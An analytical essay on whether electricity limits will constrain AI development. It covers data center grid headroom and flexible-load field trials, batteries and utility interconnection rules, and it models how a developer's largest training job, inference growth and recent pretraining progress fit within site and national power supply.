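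The method may also overstate headroom in spring and autumn because it applies the summer ceiling to April and October, when owners usually take plants and lines out of service for maintenance. PJM has said that data centers' nearly constant demand makes those seasons harder to manage (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference*, 2026). On the other hand, the estimate ignores the reserves that grids keep above their highest past demand, which could make it too low.

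The 76 GW of headroom is also shrinking as other customers connect. Construction Dive cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that power demand from American data centers will rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Any new data centers that run at full power around the clock will use headroom that flexible loads could have used.

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a later study funded by Google, used a PJM utility's real network data to model 500 MW data centers at six sites. Four of the sites lacked transmission capacity, but only for 7 to 35 hours a year. Generation shortages added about 32 hours. Grid power was available more than 99% of the time, so the Duke team's basic idea held for individual sites, at least for these six and at 500 MW.

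Brancucci and colleagues conclude that a data center that can turn down at peak hours could reach full operation three to five years sooner. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that a data center takes two years to build and major transmission upgrades take five to seven. The data center would also have to pay for generating capacity to cover any load it wants guaranteed. Making a fifth of the load interruptible avoided only 273 MW of the 2,170 MW of new plants and storage otherwise needed per gigawatt of demand.

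In Duke's 2026 follow-up, Ross and Ewing modeled what utilities would build over the next decade and did not revise the 76 GW figure. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) estimates that flexibility would save $40 billion to $150 billion in most scenarios. If data centers disconnected during the most expensive 1% or 2% of hours, the country would need up to 15% less new gas capacity, or about 12 GW, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. If half of data center demand were flexible all year, nearly half of the new gas plants would be unnecessary.

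In May 2026, EPRI published a method for estimating headroom that accounts for transmission limits, generator constraints and minute-by-minute changes. Planners can apply it region by region, which will probably be more useful than another national total.

### Which work can turn down

Inference is more flexible than pretraining in where it can run, but pretraining tends to be more flexible in when it can run. A pretraining run can save a checkpoint (a stored copy of its state), stop for three hours and resume.

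A data center can also slow its chips. The power a chip spends on computing is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f the clock speed, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If voltage and clock speed fell by the same proportion, a chip running 10% slower would use 0.9³, or 73%, of the power. Real chips save less because some of their power use doesn't depend on speed. Pausing chips is less efficient. An idle H100 still draws about a seventh of its full power, so cutting a cluster's GPU power by 25% means pausing about 29% of its chips.

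Both methods get harder in one large synchronized run, where a cut at one site holds up all the others. Suppose a run spans 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's design, and each faces power cuts in 85 hours of the year. If the whole run stopped for every cut and no two cuts coincided, it would lose 1,955 hours, or 22% of the year. The real loss would be smaller because sites on the same grid tend to run short of power at the same time. If the developer instead gave the affected site less text to process, as Epoch AI suggests, the run would lose about 0.25% of its computing.

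Idle chips are expensive even when nobody is waiting for their output. Epoch AI's design implies a cost of $24 million per megawatt for buildings and racks. If they last five years, that comes to about $550 for every megawatt-hour they could use. This is several times the usual price of electricity, so an operator has little reason to switch off just to save on its power bill.

Inference for live users can't be delayed, but some of it can run at a data center in another region. Construction Dive reports that software from the startup Emerald AI shifted a data center's work from Virginia to Illinois without loss of service quality. Shifting inference is hardest on summer afternoons, when many requests coincide with heavy use of air conditioning. The overlap should be smaller where electricity demand peaks on winter mornings, before most people start work.

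Other inference, such as summarizing a company's archive, can run later. Rollout generation can be moved to another site or delayed, though the trainer eventually runs out of fresh rollouts. For a grid operator, whether someone is waiting for the result is therefore a more useful distinction than training versus inference, since both include work of each kind.

### What the field trials measured

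The best-documented trial took place in May 2025 at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how Emerald AI's software managed 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs running a mix of training, fine-tuning and inference. Each job was labeled with the slowdown its user would accept over three to six hours: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then slowed chips, paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs.

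Two local utilities asked for the cluster's power use to stay 25% below its average for three hours. They wanted it to fall and recover over 15 minutes, without a surge afterward as paused jobs caught up. The cluster met these terms on two high-demand days. In a replay of California's August 2020 grid emergency, it also cut power by 15% and then by another 10%. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

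The trial is good evidence that software can follow a utility's instructions precisely, but it was tiny. At 400 W each, the 256 chips draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was around 25 kilowatts. No job used more than 64 GPUs, so the software could pause some jobs and leave others alone, which isn't possible when one pretraining run fills a campus. Pretraining also lost more speed than fine-tuning or inference at moderate power limits. The software left live inference untouched, and the researchers measured only the GPUs' power, not the whole building's. Most of the researchers worked for Emerald AI, which sells the software.

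Later trials went further in some respects. Construction Dive reports that Emerald AI's software cut an AI load in Britain by more than a third in under a minute. In Oregon, an AI data center cut its power by 20% in simulated weather emergencies, using signals from the utility Portland General Electric. EPRI's demonstrations have reached cuts of up to 40%. The partners planned a test at Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, that was due to open in late 2026 and would be roughly a thousand times the size of the Phoenix cluster.

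Google has moved from trials to contracts for flexible data center demand. Norris and colleagues note that it has long postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in places such as Oregon, Nebraska and Taiwan. It then agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to shift or reduce data center demand, according to the news page for the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth*. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Google had signed 1 GW of such agreements by March 2026. This promised reduction is about 1.3% of the Duke estimate. Norris has taken an energy policy job at Google.

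### What batteries change

A battery lets a data center draw less power from the grid without slowing any computing, which suits live inference. When training is spread across linked sites and one of them has to cut its grid use, a battery there keeps the whole run going.

The size of the battery depends on how long the cuts last. Suppose a 500 MW campus has 400 MW of guaranteed power and 100 MW that the utility can interrupt. Covering the Duke team's average cut of 1.7 hours takes 170 megawatt-hours of storage. But Brancucci and colleagues found that transmission shortages lasted 4 to 16 hours, so the battery would need to hold 400 to 1,600 megawatt-hours to cover them. At a guessed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, the largest battery would cost $400 million, or about 3% of the $12 billion cost of the campus and its racks. That is affordable for a developer that would otherwise wait years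 for a line.

Batteries help less in a long shortage because they have to recharge between cuts. EPRI's basic class for flexible data centers covers rare shortages of up to five hours, and a more demanding class covers shortages of up to 24 hours. A campus aiming for the second class would probably combine a battery with slower computing or on-site generators.

### What grid operators offer in return

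Isaac Barrow, who manages data center growth at Portland General Electric, says existing payments for cutting demand are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will respond. A faster grid connection is worth much more to them. If a gigawatt of inference earns up to $100 billion a year, as Holbrook and colleagues estimate, losing 0.25% of that revenue costs at most $250 million. Opening a year earlier brings in up to 400 times as much.

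PJM has had trouble turning this bargain into rules. In December 2025 FERC ordered it to create new services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Under the non-firm service, a data center pays no capacity charge but gets power only when transmission is available and there is no emergency, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains. FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026, according to the National Law Review.

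PJM also wanted to let new data centers connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. On October 9, FERC rejected most of that plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused their filings on flexible loads.

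Texas moved earlier, in 2022, when its grid operator, ERCOT, created an interim process for large loads that wanted to connect within two years. ERCOT proposed letting loads connect more megawatts if they would follow its dispatch instructions. By 2023 it had signed up more than 750 MW of such load, mostly cryptocurrency miners. One miner cut its use by as much as 95% at peak hours and in one month earned more from this than from mining. Miners lose very little by stopping, so their behavior is a poor guide to what an AI company would do. In 2025 the state passed Senate Bill 6, which requires new loads of 75 MW or more to accept cuts during grid emergencies.

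In California, Pacific Gas and Electric's Flex Connect program gives some large loads quicker service if they cut back when the local system is constrained. The utility's older program for interruptible customers limits cuts to 180 hours a year, about twice the 85 hours behind the Duke figure.

The hardest term to settle is who controls the power cutoff. Silicon Valley Power, which serves 58 data centers around Santa Clara, is preparing a pilot in which it signals an NVIDIA data center to reduce its load. Chris Karwick, its chief operating officer, told Construction Dive that the utility must also control the breaker that can cut off any data center given a faster connection, and called this "non-negotiable". Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's work on flexible data centers, says operators find this very hard to accept because a sudden cutoff could damage their hardware.

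A sudden cutoff can also harm the grid. On July 22, 2026, a routine transmission fault caused data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators at once, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). The switch disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. In November PJM asked FERC to approve rules that would keep large computing loads connected through such faults. A flexible data center in PJM may therefore soon have to stay connected during a fault and still turn down when the operator asks.

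## One developer's power budget as the mix of work changes

Pretraining, rollouts and serving users all draw on the same company's power. Three numbers decide whether that power runs into a site limit. Let P be the total power of a developer's data centers, f the share of P that its largest tightly coupled job uses while it runs, and S the most power that its largest site, or group of linked sites, can supply. The site limit binds when

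f × P > S

Suppose a developer has 6 GW of power in total (P) and 1 GW at its largest site (S), and its largest training job uses a fraction f of the total. If f is 0.4, the job needs 2.4 GW, so the developer has to link more sites, build a bigger one or accept a smaller job. If f is 0.15, the job needs 0.9 GW and fits on one site, and the other 5.1 GW can go wherever there is power. The site's power limit binds when f exceeds S/P, which is about 17% here.

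| P | S | Largest job at f = 0.4 | Largest job at f = 0.15 | Share at which the limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GW | 1 GW | 2.4 GW | 0.9 GW | 17% |
| 12 GW | 1 GW | 4.8 GW | 1.8 GW | 8% |
| 12 GW | 2 GW | 4.8 GW | 1.8 GW | 17% |

If P doubles to 12 GW, a job with a 15% share needs 1.8 GW and no longer fits. The developer must either cut the share to about 8% or find a site twice as large.

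### How long a falling share helps

With S at 1 GW, cutting f from 0.4 to 0.15 raises the largest budget that avoids the limit from 2.5 GW to 6.7 GW. For a developer whose power grows 2.5-fold a year, that is worth about 13 months. After that, f would have to keep falling by 60% a year, unless the sites grew too. With each growth rate written as a yearly multiple, a developer that starts below the limit stays below it as long as

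growth in f × growth in P ≤ growth in S

A developer's power could realistically grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives OpenAI's power as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, the forecast implies 2.5-fold annual growth from the end of 2025.

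Large sites grew about as fast for a while, as xAI's did until mid-2026. Their growth looks slower over the next few years, since the largest campus planned for 2028 has only about twice the power of today's largest.

The share of Anthropic's power that a training job on one campus can use will probably shrink as the company grows. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which mainly serves Anthropic, had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's total was about 1.4 GW, according to a memo that OpenAI wrote about its competitor, so a single job on that campus could have used about 43% of it. Outside forecasters expect Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. At that size, a job filling New Carlisle, which now has 1,037 MW, would use 17% to 21% of Anthropic's power, and one filling OpenAI's 824 MW Abilene campus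 would use 14% to 16% of OpenAI's. The example of 6 GW and 1 GW therefore roughly fits both companies.

### What is known about the largest job's share

No developer publishes f, but the share of its computing budget that goes to research and development (R&D) sets an upper limit. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly half went to R&D and most of the rest to serving users. Anthropic spent more than half on research and training. If R&D used half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, that was 950 MW, so even a job that used every research chip would have fitted on one of today's largest campuses. At 6 GW, half would be 3 GW, well above the capacity of any single site.

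The largest job would never use all of the R&D power, because R&D also covers small experiments, synthetic data, rollouts and tests of ideas that fail. If half of all power goes to R&D, an f of 0.4 would require one job to take 80% of the R&D power. An f of 0.15 would require 30%, which is easier to believe.

Anthropic has started to publish some figures on how it divides its computing. It estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D computing and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure gives the size of the largest run, which this model requires.

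The sizes of finished runs are a second guide, and they point to a much smaller f. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI credits Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses heavily, with the power of 754 H100s per megawatt of IT power. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If 30% of that goes into useful training, as in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, one megawatt running for 100 days does

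754 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 operations

A run of 10^26 operations would then need 26 MW for 100 days, or 86 MW if the company wanted it finished in 30. Those figures are 2% and 6% of the power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Such a run would be too large for many small substation sites but would fit in an ordinary large data center.

The result is different if training compute follows its longer trend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is still the largest known training run. On the same trend, a model released at the end of 2026 would need about ten times as much compute, or 5 × 10^27 operations. At the efficiency of the 10 GW design, training it in 100 days would take about 0.75 GW of IT power, or 13% of a 6 GW budget. Training it in 50 days would double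 the share to 25% and exceed the limit.

The two guides give run sizes that differ by a factor of about 50. McCandlish's statement is more direct evidence, but it covers most of one company's released models and none of its unreleased ones, which may be larger. Epoch AI also warns that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. An f between 2% and 15% seems likely for now, so pretraining probably still fits on one campus at the leading companies, though with little room to spare if f is near 15%.

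As reinforcement learning grows, f falls. Outside observers think xAI spent nearly as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Most reinforcement learning computing goes to rollouts, which a developer can spread across sites, as INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 showed. If pretraining is half of a run's computing and runs for the full 100 days, the coupled job in the trend example needs about 0.38 GW, or 6% of the budget.

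### Whether inference is taking a larger share

Growth in inference would also lower f. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure measures what the chips could produce if companies used them to run agents, so it doesn't show that inference is taking a larger share of computing. Each unit of computing now delivers about 1.8 times as much agent output as it did a year earlier. If demand for agents had also grown 4.6-fold, inference would have needed 2.6 times the computing and its share would not have changed. The share rises only if demand grows faster than that.

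Serving customers has very likely taken a larger share of Anthropic's chips in 2026 than it did in 2025. The company's revenue run rate grew about fivefold in five months, from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly to near $45 billion by May. Its computing bill only doubled, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Higher prices and more efficient chips could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

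Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis disagreed in a January interview, saying that training still used most of the power in AI and was growing about as fast as inference, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). He argued that every developer has a financial reason to train the model that will bring in next year's revenue. The two views may be compatible, because the interview came before the surge in demand for agents, and "training" in such estimates may well include experiments and rollouts. If it does, training could keep a steady majority of the power while f falls, because f counts only the largest coupled job.

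### Pretraining is improving again

A developer that gets more out of pretraining has a reason to give it more power, and in 2026 OpenAI started getting more out of it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, measured on unseen code from its own software. The loss is the average of

−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. In terms of p, the typical probability of the right token went from 37% to 40% to 47%.

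*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, nearly three years apart. OpenAI's power grew nearly tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so for most of that time the added power produced other kinds of progress. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly equal pretraining losses, but o3 scores 149 on a capability index where GPT-4o scores 127, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

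The acceleration might partly be a measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. 机器之心 describes a steep drop for an unreleased November model. Two companies with different test data are less likely to share the same error.

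For the power budget, it matters whether the gains came from bigger jobs or better methods. OpenAI's chart can't settle this because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against the number of training operations. Until someone publishes it, there are three partial clues:

- McCandlish's figure suggests that Anthropic reached the frontier with runs no bigger than many from 2024 and 2025.
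- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public data and recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, that is about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than McCandlish's ceiling.
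- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing for several larger runs in quick succession.

gw's post is a guess from public information, as gw admits, but it fits the kink in the curve. If it is right, part of OpenAI's gain came from bigger jobs and the current pace is temporary. Either way, better methods don't necessarily free up power. A developer who can train the same model with half the electricity can instead use as much electricity as before to train a better one, and a company in a race will usually do that. So f could rise in 2027. At 12 GW, raising f from 15% to 20% would lift the largest job from 1.8 to 2.4 GW, more than any single site is likely to supply by then.

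A site limit could slow a developer's progress only so much, however. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved in capability 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a developer whose pretraining stopped improving would still improve its models' capabilities at about half its previous pace. A site limit would slow progress much less, since better data and recipes would keep improving runs of a fixed size.

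Policy could also change f. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, and Anthropic has noted that such limits would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. That would shift power toward rollouts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. In its hypothetical example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. A company with 6 GW would then use 1.2 GW for all capabilities research, so its largest research job would almost certainly fit on one campus. Site limits would hardly matter under such a rule, but the company's total power would stay the same.

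### How much power the whole country can add

Spreading work across sites doesn't reduce P, so a developer that escapes every site limit still needs the grid or its own plants to supply the total. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a June report by SemiAnalysis, has the most detailed American forecast. It forecasts that data centers will add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030, while power plants will add only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, rising to a little over 20 GW by the end of the decade. That new capacity also has to serve factories and homes.

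Dependable capacity is much smaller than nameplate capacity. Grid planners credit each plant with the output they can count on in the hours when a shortage is most likely. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 GW of nameplate capacity a year. But all the solar farms stop producing at about the same time, so each new one does less to prevent an evening shortage. Once a grid has enough four-hour batteries, the remaining risk is shortages longer than four hours, which another four-hour battery doesn't fix. Gas plants get much more credit, but fewer than 10 GW a year will open in 2026 and 2027. Turbines and large transformers now take three to four years to arrive instead of about 18 months.

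The forecasters then calculate

headroom = dependable supply − peak demand − required reserves

and find that it is near zero now and turns negative across the country by 2027. PJM is already short by this measure. Its capacity auction for 2027 and 2028 secured a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a gap of about 6.5 GW. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, expects shortfalls over the next decade in 13 of the 23 areas it assesses.

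This is consistent with the Duke University estimate of 76 GW of headroom, because only customers who cut back at the peak can use that headroom. For a rough calculation of how long it could last, suppose yearly data center additions grow steadily from 21 GW to 84 GW, firm supply grows by 15 to 20 GW a year, and data centers get all the new supply. The total shortfall would reach 19 GW by the end of 2027, 44 GW by the end of 2028 and 85 GW by the end of 2029, so flexible loads would use up the 76 GW during 2029. Growth in other demand would bring that date forward, and on-site generation would delay it.

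The date depends heavily on the demand forecast. If data centers kept adding 21 GW a year, the same headroom would last more than 12 years. SemiAnalysis builds its demand figures from individual buildings and expected chip sales. This method is reasonable for sites already under construction but much less reliable for 2030, because construction hasn't begun on most of those buildings and the forecast assumes that customers will keep paying for what the data centers produce.

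The assumption about firm service is also open to some doubt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues leave flexible loads for a later article and expect on-site plants to be the main solution. But they also report that many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and aim for only 99% uptime, which allows 88 hours of outage a year. Duke's 76 GW would require partial cuts in about 85 hours a year. A company that already tolerates that much outage should be able to tolerate the partial cuts, as long as it has some warning.

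### Whether power will slow AI

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call generation a major bottleneck for data centers on the grid. They also describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, often without penalty. Executives at NextEra and Microsoft have also named power as a limit, but only at particular sites. A developer can work around that limit by linking campuses.

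Epoch AI thinks other constraints matter more. Its May article expects the leading companies' growth to slow when they run out of other people's chips to take over, since the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If their computing quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years:

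0.20 × (4/3)^5 ≈ 0.84

After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Quadrupling would require total spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which studied how Anthropic pays for its buildout, argues that money isn't the immediate problem either.

Both groups expect the buildout to continue and differ mainly on how hard the power will be to find. SemiAnalysis predicts both a grid shortage and record construction, because it expects developers to generate their own power for well over half of new data centers from 2028 onward. It also argues that electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI computing that a developer will pay almost any price to get it sooner.

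The optimistic case relies on equipment that nobody has installed yet. SemiAnalysis expects the market for on-site generators at data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, but it expected only about 3 GW of American IT capacity to run on such plants by the end of 2026. If permits, pipelines or engine factories fall behind, computing will grow more slowly. OpenAI's computing quadrupled each year while its power tripled, so better chips contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year. If its power had grown only 1.5-fold a year, its computing would have doubled each year. In the next year or two, delays to individual projects seem more likely than a national ceiling on power, but the risk of a ceiling grows toward 2029 if demand follows the SemiAnalysis forecast.

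### Whether serving users takes power from research

Power used to serve users isn't available to train models. If a developer with 6 GW uses half for serving, it has 3 GW left for R&D. If customer demand then pushes serving to 70% and the total can't grow, R&D falls to 1.8 GW, a 40% cut.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a sense of the damage:

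software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45

A 40% cut in research power would leave 60% of the computing. With the same labor, software progress would then run at 0.6^0.45, or about 79% of its former speed. The exponents are one researcher's guess, and the formula leaves out the gains from training on more computing, which would also shrink.

But revenue from serving customers also pays for more power. In this example, the developer has 3 GW for research again once its total power reaches 10 GW, even with 70% going to customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tadepalli argues that a large increase in R&D computing explains much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, which happened while its sales were growing at record speed. This is fairly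 good evidence that inference growth has not yet slowed Anthropic's research overall, although it doesn't show how fast the research would have gone with fewer customers.

Some inference is part of research. The 12% of Anthropic's R&D computing that went to AI-driven work in July was partly used to run models as agents, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. In Greenblatt's formula, this computing adds to labor, so it can speed up progress even though it competes with experiments for chips. A developer would stop adding agents when another experiment became more valuable than another agent.

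Moving inference to small sites frees campus power for pretraining only if the shortage is at the campus itself. If the whole grid is short, the small sites have no spare power either, so the move doesn't help. Similarly, as long as factories sell every chip they make, each GPU installed at a substation in Ohio leaves one fewer for a campus in Texas.

The power shortage should be worst in the months after a jump in demand, because demand can grow much faster than power supply. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in about five months, while even the fast buildout of Colossus 2 took 16 months. In the spring, Anthropic covered part of the shortfall by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic power immediately but added none to the national supply, and it left xAI with fewer chips for its own models.
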